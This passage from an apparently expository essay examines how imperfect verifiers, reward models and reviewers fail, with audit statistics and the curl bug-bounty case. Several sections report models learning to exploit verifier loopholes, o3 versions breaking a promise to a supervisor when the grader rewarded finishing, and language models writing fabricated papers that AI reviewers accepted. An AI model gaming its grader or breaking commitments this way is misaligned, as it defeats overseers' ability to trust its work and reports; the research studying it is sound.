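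Yano and colleagues can estimate n* without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores collected so far, and treat the curve with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the curve for wrong answers is wider, they estimate n* and stop after that many samples or 32, whichever is larger.

They tested the rule on stored answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each pair of problem and generator. With a reward model that was particularly easy to overoptimize, stopping early was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy declined, and it used far fewer samples. On datasets where accuracy kept rising, the rule did not improve it.

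The rule's weak point is its assumption that the higher curve contains the correct answers. Yano and colleagues find that this assumption seldom fails for the reward models they tested. But if a filter systematically scores a type of wrong answer above the correct ones, the rule will treat those wrong answers as correct, and the mistake can't be detected from the scores.

### Training on accepted outputs

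Many developers also train their models on a filter's decisions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each problem several times, an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts receive the same reward as correct ones.

This need not reduce correctness. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are wrong but accepted, and 40% are rejected. If training simply reproduced the mix of accepted answers, the model would be right 50% of the time and would never fail the check. Half of its accepted answers would still be wrong.

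Gradient-based training can do worse, because it reinforces most strongly what the model already does often. In the simplest mathematical model, which has one adjustable preference for each kind of answer, the balance changes at the rate

growth of log(accepted errors / correct answers) = (share of accepted errors − share of correct answers) × rejection rate

The more common kind therefore pulls ahead, most quickly while the filter still rejects a lot. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probability of others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that accepted errors can gain on correct answers this way too, if whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely than correct ones.

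They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Its task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied it would pass without solving the task. The researchers first trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failing answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

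The acceptance-rate identity implies that the false-acceptance rate had reached about 99%, although nobody had changed the verifier. The model had stopped making the mistakes that the verifier could catch. Copying a hint is presumably much easier to learn than applying the rules, which would explain why an even starting mix ended so lopsided. The experiment shows how bad the outcome can get, but not how often it gets that bad, since the researchers built the loophole and taught the model to use it.

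### Padded explanations

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a less artificial loophole. Their models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features of the situation determined each decision. The researchers could therefore compute the true quality of every explanation during training, which is rarely possible outside mathematics and code.

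One of the imperfect verifiers rewarded an explanation if the features it cited were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for also citing irrelevant features. After 150 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.940 with this verifier on held-out cases, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The same model trained with the exact reward reached a true score of 0.871.

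The damage recurred in a second implementation, but it was smaller. In all ten runs, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier ended up worse than one trained with the exact reward, and in seven of them the difference exceeded two standard errors. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the discrepancy, but none accounted for it.

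A verifier can also fail by accepting everything. One version rewarded any explanation that gave the right decision, whatever reasons it cited. The rejection rate soon fell to zero, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and its true score fell slightly to 0.714.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can exploit a loophole out of habit, without representing the grader at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated whether training also teaches models to work out what a grader rewards. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

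The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
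|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. The models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on harmless matters of coding style. Their sensitivity to what users and developers preferred changed comparatively little. The trend was uneven across tasks, and released models also go through safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people use.

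*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, distinguishes this tendency from reward hacking. A model that habitually skips difficult tests is hacking its reward even if it has no concept of a grader, while a model that always tries to work out what the grader rewards may behave well as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The two tendencies are related, however. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards followed the grader's supposed coding preferences more than the unmodified model did, with an average gap of 86 percentage points rather than 33.

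If a generator fools the filter, acceptance is poor evidence of quality, because the generator's proposals differ from those of a well-intentioned one in exactly the cases the filter gets wrong.

### Why a falling rejection rate can be a warning

If a model learns to fool its filter, the rejection rate falls. In the digit experiment it ended at 0.6%, a selection pressure of only 0.006 nats, because training had already moved the generator toward outputs that the filter wrongly accepts. Output can therefore be heavily optimized against the filter even when the rejection rate after training is low.

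Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Two worlds can have the same model and verifier even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, which are identical in both worlds, so it produces the same answers, rewards and updates. No monitor that relies on this record alone can tell the two worlds apart, however detailed the record is.

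Someone who knows the subject can tell by reading the answers, but that person is adding information about correctness. Moya and colleagues used such information in training by checking a random quarter of the accepted answers and steering the model away from the errors they found. The model's correctness ended at 95.2% instead of 2.2%.

### Accepted errors that return to the pipeline

Many research systems store what the filter accepts and use it to produce further proposals, so an accepted error can affect later rounds. Suppose a system makes 10,000 proposals per round, half of them are invalid, and the filter accepts 1% of the invalid ones. Each round then adds 50 errors. If the number of new valid results starts at 1,000 and halves each round, the system has about 2,000 valid results and 500 errors after ten rounds. Errors then make up 20% of the whole collection and 96% of what the tenth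 round added.

*NOVA* gives a formula for how accurate the filter would have to be. Let m be the share of proposals that are both new and valid, u the share that are invalid, and c the share of errors we are willing to accept among the additions. If new results are rare enough that repeats within a round don't matter, the requirement is

f ≤ (t·m / u) × c / (1 − c)

In the example, keeping errors to 5% of the additions means the filter can accept only about 1% of invalid proposals in the first round and one in 49,000 by the tenth.

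Retraining on the stored results makes the problem worse, because the generator becomes more likely to repeat an accepted error. In NOVA's mathematical model, this effect compounds over successive rounds. If each round doubles the ratio of a stored error's probability to that of an undiscovered valid result, that ratio is about a thousand times as high after ten rounds. The system may then never find the valid result, even though it could have at the start.

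The model also includes a partial remedy, pulling every new version of the generator back towards a fixed original, for example by continuing to train on the original data. This limits how far stored errors can distort the search but doesn't remove them. False rejections are less serious, because the system will eventually find each valid result as long as the generator keeps producing it and the filter accepts it with some minimum probability.

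### Papers written for AI reviewers

People can also adapt to a filter, even without access to a model's training. An author can ask a language model to review a paper, revise it and repeat this until the review is favourable. If the conference uses a similar model to review submissions, the author has already revised the paper to suit the filter.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how much purely cosmetic revision raises AI review scores. They had a language model rewrite papers based on their AI reviews, without any new research. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, and the papers became more alike. Authors can do this openly, since most conferences allow them to improve their writing with AI.

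Deliberate fraud can also fool a filter. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them, depending on the type of deception. The reviewers often flagged signs of dishonesty and still gave a score high enough for acceptance. Asking them to look for fabrication helped little, and they detected it with barely better accuracy than chance.

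The fabricated papers were written without using the reviewers' feedback, so a persistent fraudster who used it might do better. But the reviewers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and the 82% is the highest of several results. Guo's comparison of two Claude versions showed that newer reviewing models can be far stricter, though a stricter model isn't necessarily better at spotting invented data.

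A strict cutoff also increases the relative advantage of gaming the score. If scores follow a normal distribution, raising a paper's score by a tenth of a standard deviation increases its chance of acceptance from 50% to 54% at a lenient conference, and from 5% to 6.1% at a strict one. The absolute gain is smaller at the strict conference, but authors who game the score there are 22% more likely to get in than equally good authors who don't, compared with 8% at the lenient one. Bug bounties, which pay for accepted reports, create similar incentives.

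### Checkers that accept nothing false

The argument from reward hacking has little force against formal mathematics, as long as the formal statement matches what people meant. If a proof checker's false-acceptance rate is zero, there are no errors for selection to favour or for a generator to learn. All three nats of selection pressure then go towards correct proofs, and a model can pass the checker only by proving the theorem.

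Most checkers are less reliable than that, because they are ordinary software and have bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematical answers, structured commands and code, along with stricter versions of each. Simple optimization methods quickly got high rewards from the faulty checkers with mostly incorrect answers. With the stricter versions, reward tracked correctness.

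The second result is less informative than it seems, because Ray used the strict checkers themselves as the measure of correctness, so the comparison couldn't reveal their mistakes. Better evidence comes from the test cases that Ray had labelled in advance, where the strict checkers accepted no wrong answers. But one of the stricter mathematics checkers also accepted fewer answer formats, and a checker that requires a particular format may reject correct work from a generator that formats its answers differently.

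### Scores that penalize the unfamiliar

When no sound checker exists, a system can give less weight to high scores for unfamiliar proposals. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtracted the weighted error from the reward model's score and picked the answer with the highest result.

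They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and drew up to 512 answers per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1% at 512 answers.

The results on other problems raise doubts about how much the reward model contributed. The table shows accuracy at 512 draws. The small network was trained only on GSM8K in every case.

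| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Outside GSM8K, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model. So the penalty on unfamiliar answers does protect against a bad reward model, but part of that protection comes from ignoring the model's scores. Favoring typical answers suits problems whose correct answers look ordinary. In a search for new proofs or molecules, the best proposal may be very unusual, and the penalty could cause it to be rejected.

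### Cases without reward hacking

An imperfect filter doesn't always make the selected answers worse. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of tasks, with 32 answers per problem. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring answers, roughly the top eighth, were at least as good as the average answer. The other six combinations all involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. There, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers instead of taking a single answer lowered the share of correct programs by 17.1 percentage points with the worst reward model, and by 7.6 points with a much larger one from NVIDIA.

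A system can therefore limit its draws on the tasks where they do harm. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose limits and the other half to test them, and the limits raised accuracy by about 9 points on the six bad combinations. Unlike the stopping rule of Yano and colleagues, this method requires correct labels for a sample of answers. Gui and colleagues also can't rule out a decline beyond 32 draws, since rare errors may not appear until the number of draws is much larger.

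Training against an imperfect filter can also improve correctness. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, both acceptance and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

The kind of mistake a verifier makes also matters. Arunkumar and colleagues trained one model with a verifier that lacked one of the access rules, so it often scored good explanations too low. The model's true score still rose to 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another, about as high as with the exact reward, because the verifier mostly ranked explanations in the right order. Using a language model as the judge also did no measurable harm, though the researchers tried only one judge in a single run.

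Before training, they had measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to score too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did roughly two to three times as much damage as those that scored too low. But they also cite Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), who added random errors to a mathematics checker and found false rejections more harmful than false acceptances. The findings are compatible because a model can learn to exploit an error only if it recurs predictably, as when a verifier never penalizes the extra five features in an explanation that cites eight.

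## Whether audits can separate the generator's quality from the filter's errors

The researchers who trained models to explain access rules could measure their verifiers' mistakes because a program could compute the right answer. Most pipelines have no such program, and often the only known figure is the rejection rate. A rate of 95% can come from a weak generator, a successful search or a filter that is too strict, and people who disagree about the cause are assuming different values for the filter's errors, t and f. An audit, a second and more careful judgment of some proposals, can measure those errors.

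### Correcting the acceptance rate

The acceptance-rate identity, a = t·p + f·(1 − p), can be written as a = f + (t − f)·p. Subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical screening, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 5% of a model's answers are correct, this judge accepts 33% of all the answers. When the true accuracy is above 75%, the raw acceptance rate understates it.

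The correction works badly when a is close to f, which is common in pipelines that reject almost everything. The table shows the estimated share of good proposals when the filter accepts 5%.

| False-acceptance rate (f) | p if t is 80% | p if t is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 38% |
| 4% | 1.3% | 17% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | −1.4% | −25% |

With t at 80% and f at 4%, an error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate of p by about 1.3 points, which is as large as the estimate itself. Suppose an auditor runs 100 known-bad proposals through the filter and it accepts four. The 95% interval for f is then about 1% to 10%, so p could be anything from zero to about 5%. Even with 1,000 such proposals and 40 acceptances, p could be anything from zero to almost 3%.

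The estimate of p is also unstable when t is close to f. The filter then accepts good and bad proposals at nearly the same rate, and dividing by the small difference magnifies any measurement error. If t equals f, the acceptance rate contains no information about p.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the first problem. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. A separate study had found one false positive among 32 people without the virus, which puts f at about 3%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having tested only 32 uninfected people. If that study had found one more false positive, the estimate would have been −1%.

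A negative estimate means that the assumed t and f could not have produced the observed rate. Some researchers replace it with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does, which removes the impossible number but adds no evidence. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval also performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts. They also recommend dividing the human labels unequally between good and bad items. With p at 1.3%, t at 80% and f at 4%, the best division is about 37 bad items for every good one, because nearly all the uncertainty is in f.

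### An audit of a whole run

*VisionFoundry* avoided most of these difficulties by checking rejected images as well as accepted ones. It ran its synthetic-image pipeline until the AI verifier had accepted 100 images, which took 140 attempts, and then judged all 140 by hand.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Bad | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 140 |

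The true-acceptance rate t is 99/109, or 90.8%, and the false-acceptance rate f is 1/31, or 3.2%. The base rate p is 109/140, or 77.9%. The correction must give the same figure because all the numbers come from the same 140 images: (71.4% − 3.2%) / (90.8% − 3.2%) = 77.9%. Someone who has judged a random sample of all proposals can count the good ones, and needs the correction only when t and f come from a different sample.

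The audit also shows that three quarters of the rejections came from the generator's errors and one quarter from the verifier's. The verifier rejected 28.6% of the images. Bad images accounted for 21.4 percentage points of that rate, and good images for 7.1. The verifier wrongly rejected an image of a forklift that faced the camera as the description required, and it wrongly accepted one of a sailboat whose bow pointed right instead of left.

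The estimate of p is fairly solid, to within about seven percentage points either way. The estimate of f is based on a single accepted error, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. That uncertainty hardly matters for VisionFoundry, where most images are good. But if another team applied these error rates to a generator with a 5% acceptance rate, it could only conclude that p was somewhere between zero and about 5%. The VisionFoundry team calls its figure for human-verifier agreement "indicative rather than universal".

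### Error rates borrowed from another generator

Because human labels are expensive, a team could measure an AI judge's t and f once, on one model's answers, and reuse those values to correct the judge's verdicts on every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using biology questions with known answers and Mistral Large as the judge.

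| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the comparison much worse than no correction, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. The judge was far better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its t − f was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

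Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for every model before trusting a correction, and treating a large difference between models as a warning. A small difference doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models were similar enough to pass this check, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were practically equal.

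A method called PPI++ copes better with weak judges. It starts with a human-labelled sample of the same generator's answers and adds a limited adjustment:

p = share of good answers in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the full batch − its rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is just the human count. In biology the estimate correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. The method also requires new human labels for each generator, the expense that borrowing was meant to avoid.

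### When nobody judges the rejects again

Most teams, unlike VisionFoundry's, look closely at what the filter accepted, because they plan to use it, and discard the rest. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person on bail, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample.

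Checking the accepted proposals reveals precision, and a × precision is the share of all proposals that are both good and accepted. The rejected proposals could all be bad or all be good, so

a × precision ≤ p ≤ a × precision + (1 − a)

If the filter accepts 5% of proposals and 20% of those are good, then between 1% and 96% of all the generator's proposals are good. Auditing more of the accepted proposals doesn't narrow this range, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected ones were good.

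De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for missing outcomes, such as giving more weight to accepted proposals that resemble the rejected ones, often fail even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If a filter always rejects a certain kind of proposal, there are no accepted examples to reweight. The problem is worse if the filter used information that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses that case and obtains a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

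### The 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems shows how much the rejected answers that nobody graded can matter. Of the 200 accepted answers that Feng and colleagues could grade, 63 were technically correct (31.5% precision) and 13 answered the intended question (6.5% precision).

Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, but we can calculate what t would be under different assumptions about them.

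| Good answers among the 488 rejected | t if "good" means technically correct | t if it means answering the intended question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% (about 5) | 93% | 73% |
| 5% (about 24) | 72% | 35% |
| 10% (about 49) | 56% | 21% |

In the last row, Aletheia would have solved 62 of the intended problems instead of 13, and the verifier would have filtered out most of those solutions. The stricter standard makes t much more sensitive to missed answers because so few accepted answers meet it.

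By contrast, f hardly changes across the four rows. It stays between 22% and 24% if "good" means technically correct, and between 28% and 30% under the stricter standard. When most proposals are bad, an audit of the accepted ones gives a good estimate of how often the filter accepts bad proposals, but little information about how often it rejects good ones. The study is therefore better evidence about the verifier's leniency than about Aletheia's ability.

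The human grades contain some noise too. Most of the first graders worked outside their own field, and the team told them to narrow the list quickly. The count of intended solutions was at first "substantially higher" than 13, and the number that seemed new fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts looked further. Finding out whether a solution already existed, and whether it addressed the right problem, took longer than checking the mathematics.

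The way the team posed the problems also contributed to the failures, along with the generator and the verifier. Most of the 50 correct but irrelevant answers came from confusion over definitions. The website explains its conventions, but the team hadn't given that explanation to Aletheia. A better prompt might therefore have raised the 6.5% considerably with the same model and verifier. *From Solvers to Research* lists fidelity to the intended problem and correctness as separate things to report, and here the distinction changes the result by a factor of five.

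Estimating t is now easier because people and other AI systems have since solved more of these problems, and an old answer is much easier to grade against a correct solution. Rereading Aletheia's rejected answers to the solved problems would give at least a rough figure. That figure would probably be too optimistic for the whole collection, since the problems solved first tend to be the easy ones. A benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids the issue by requiring Lean proofs.

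### Human patches as a control

Another way to measure t is to slip work of known quality into the filter's queue. METR did this in its study of software maintainers by mixing the 47 already merged human changes with 296 AI-written ones. Because the maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, METR divides every AI model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

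In the notation used here, METR estimates p as a / t, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula with f set to zero. This assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change. If they approve 10% of bad changes, the same 34% implies that 41% of the model's changes are good. If they approve 20%, only 29% are good. Since a larger f lowers the estimate here, the adjusted score is an upper bound on p.

That bound is only as reliable as the 68%, which comes from about 32 approvals out of 47. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in the example could range from 43% to 63%. METR acknowledges that its published error bars omit this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some changes that their project had already merged. If so, they probably approved those more readily than equally good unfamiliar ones, and dividing by 68% would make the AI models look weaker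 than they are.

Much of the disagreement over human changes was about finishing touches. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human changes scored at least 80%. When METR used that threshold instead of outright approval, the AI models' adjusted scores were again roughly half their automated test scores. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on a few fussy reviewers.

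METR planted no changes that were known to be bad, so it couldn't measure f directly. The closest substitute was 31 AI-written changes that had failed the automated tests. These changes addressed 27 issues, and the maintainers approved at least one change for one of those issues. METR interprets this as the tests rejecting valid work, but the maintainers could equally have made the mistake. If they did, and f is about 4%, the adjusted score falls from 50% to 47%. The true f may well be higher, because changes that fail the tests tend to have more obvious faults than bad changes that pass.

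The same 31 changes are also a small audit of what the tests rejected. METR didn't choose them at random, and even for a random sample, 1 issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. In its main analysis, METR assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It reports that correcting for the 1 in 27 makes little difference.

### Interviews with ten rejected authors

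In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried a more personal audit. Shah picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected (rejected without review) and invited their authors to talk. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese press account of Shah's blog post, one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up.

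Shah met the other seven authors. Three couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers, such as what the notation meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. Another three understood the general idea but struggled with technical details. The last answered everything, but Shah found a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions, which the author acknowledged. Shah rejected all ten papers, though this last author may resubmit.

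Shah says that the exercise increased the editors' confidence in desk rejection. It does make it unlikely that half of all desk-rejected papers were good, because a random sample of ten would then contain no good papers less than once in a thousand tries. But even a random sample of ten with no good papers would be compatible with up to 26% of desk-rejected papers being good. TMLR now desk-rejects about 53% of submissions, so 26% of those would be about one submission in seven.

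Shah also picked the ten informally, knew they were heading for rejection and made the final decisions himself. A different editor who didn't know the first verdict would have provided a stronger test. The interviews measure whether authors understand their papers, not whether the papers are correct. Without similar interviews with authors whose papers went to review, we can't tell how unusual the bad answers were. In a later study, Shah and three colleagues developed an automated exam for authors, and its lowest error rate was around 20%, so some people who did the work fail such tests.

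To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of desk-rejected papers are good, Shah would need a random sample of 59 with no good ones. Eight papers took 20 to 25 hours, so 59 would take roughly 150 to 180 hours.

### Choosing an audit

The four main designs differ in what they measure and in how they can go wrong.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
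| Judging a random sample of rejects again | Good proposals that the filter missed | Expert time, mostly spent on bad proposals | The auditor's own mistakes |
| Planting known items | t from good items, f from bad ones | Finding or making realistic items | Planted items differ from the generator's |
| Accepting some proposals at random | What happens when rejects are used | Harm and expense from bad proposals | Little, if the choice is really random |
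| Adding a second filter | Good proposals that only one filter accepts | Low if the filter is automatic | Mistakes that both filters make |

A small audit of rejects is enough to show whether the filter discards a lot of good work. In the opening section's example, the harsh filter and the perfect filter both reject 95% of proposals. About 47% of the harsh filter's rejects are good, compared with none of the perfect filter's, so a random sample of 20 rejects would almost certainly be enough to tell the filters apart. Measuring a small share takes a much larger sample. If 1% of rejects are good, estimating that share to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 judgments.

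The auditor's mistakes matter more when fewer of the rejected proposals are good. Suppose 1% of them are good, and the auditor recognises all of those but also approves 2% of the bad ones. The auditor will then report that about 3% are good, three times the true figure. These mistaken approvals can make a sound filter seem to reject too many good proposals, just as a filter's own mistaken approvals make bad proposals look good.

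Planting avoids the search for rare good proposals, because the auditor decides how many to include. But the planted items need to resemble what the generator produces. Human patches may be easier or harder to approve than equally good AI-written ones, and deliberately inserted bugs may be easier to notice than a model's own.

Accepting some rejected proposals at random gives the most trustworthy evidence because it reveals their real outcomes. In Claude's protein campaigns, which sent 30 designs per target to the laboratory, the team could have reserved three of those places for randomly chosen rejects. Over 1,320 designs, that would have tested 132 rejects and lost about 36 expected hits, minus any hits among the rejects. Random acceptance is rarely an option for bail decisions or security patches because it could put people in danger.

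A second filter is useful when random acceptance is too risky. If neither filter accepts bad proposals and their mistakes are independent, t for the first filter is the share of the second filter's acceptances that the first also accepts. Applied to the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees, this method gives a t of 49% when f is zero. Shared mistakes make the estimate too high. For example, if both filters always reject the half of good proposals that look unusual, and each independently accepts 80% of the other half, the estimate is 80% but the true t is 40%.

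*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) studies a related design, in which each case goes to one of several decision-makers, some more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have detained, so their outcomes can be observed. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. The design also can't reveal outcomes for cases that every decision-maker would reject.

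A second filter can still make an audit of rejects more efficient by selecting those more likely to be good. Suppose there are 9,500 rejects, of which 95 are good. Checking 200 at random would find about two good ones. If a second filter accepts 80% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones, it will select about 546 of the rejects, including 76 good ones. Checking 200 of those would find about 28. The auditor also needs a random sample of the remaining rejects, because they include the 19 good proposals that both filters missed.

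## Whether a change in the rejection rate shows a change in the generator

An audit measures a pipeline at one moment. The rejection rate can later change even if the generator does not, because proposals become easier to submit, different people submit them, or the filter becomes stricter. Most people nevertheless conclude that the generator has become worse when the rate rises and better when it falls.

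### The cost of submitting

Before a proposal reaches a filter, someone has to decide that it is worth submitting. A person who cares only about the reward will submit it if

chance of acceptance × payoff > cost of submitting

An attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is at least its cost divided by the payoff. Suppose people could write 1,000 different security reports about a program, and each accepted report pays $1,000. Of these, 50 are strong and each have a 60% chance of acceptance, 150 are middling with a 20% chance, and 800 are weak with a 2% chance.

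| Cost per report | Lowest chance worth trying | Reports submitted | Accepted | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 30% | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| $100 | 10% | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| $10 | 1% | 1,000 | 76 | 92% |

Every row includes the same 50 strong reports, and their chance of acceptance doesn't change. When reports are easier to submit, weaker ones are added, which more than doubles both the rejection rate and the number of accepted reports.

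The extra reports take up reviewers' time. If each report takes two hours to check, reviewers spend about 3 hours for every strong report they accept and 100 hours for every weak one. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a security vendor, for an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and spending half an hour checking each one would cost $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce a finding and $36 to check it.

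A smaller payoff has the same effect as a higher cost. If an accepted report paid only $40 and still cost $10 to submit, people would need at least a 25% chance of acceptance, so they would submit only the strong reports. The rule assumes that people can judge their chances, which is doubtful if an AI system wrote the report and they don't understand it.

### Security reports to curl

Stenberg leads curl, an open-source program and code library that transfers data over the internet. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid for reports of vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine reports, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 had turned out to be genuine by then, down from about 15% in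 2024.

About 20% of the 2025 reports were "AI slop". One example from Stenberg's slides described a faulty function that didn't exist and a crash that had never happened. Leaving out the slop raises the genuine share only to about 6%, so most of the decline came from other bad reports. Stenberg often suspected AI behind those too, but couldn't be certain.

LWN, a Linux news site, describes what the curl project tried. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project ended the bounty, blaming "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Yet Stenberg already knew of more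 than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The average report had become much worse even though some people were using the same technology very well.

The project also left HackerOne, the platform that had handled its reports, but returned in March 2026. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out any reward. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost every report now involved AI. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since the spring.

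### Why the rate recovered

According to the cost rule, making reports easier to submit raises the number accepted and lowers the acceptance rate, while ending a bounty lowers the number and raises the rate. At curl, both the number and the rate rose.

Suppose curl had received 100 reports in 2025, 5 of them genuine. If 67 of the bad reports had stopped coming when the bounty ended, the share of genuine reports would have risen to 15%, but there would still have been only 5 of them. Doubling the volume and tripling that share gives 200 reports, about 30 of them genuine. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from sending slop, but that can't explain the 25 additional vulnerabilities.

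Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says that HackerOne did almost nothing new and that many projects not using it have seen the same improvement. When he asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects confirmed the trend, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel. Few of these projects are likely to have ended a bounty at the same time, so the poll is decent evidence for better tools, although people who have noticed a trend are more likely to answer a question about it.

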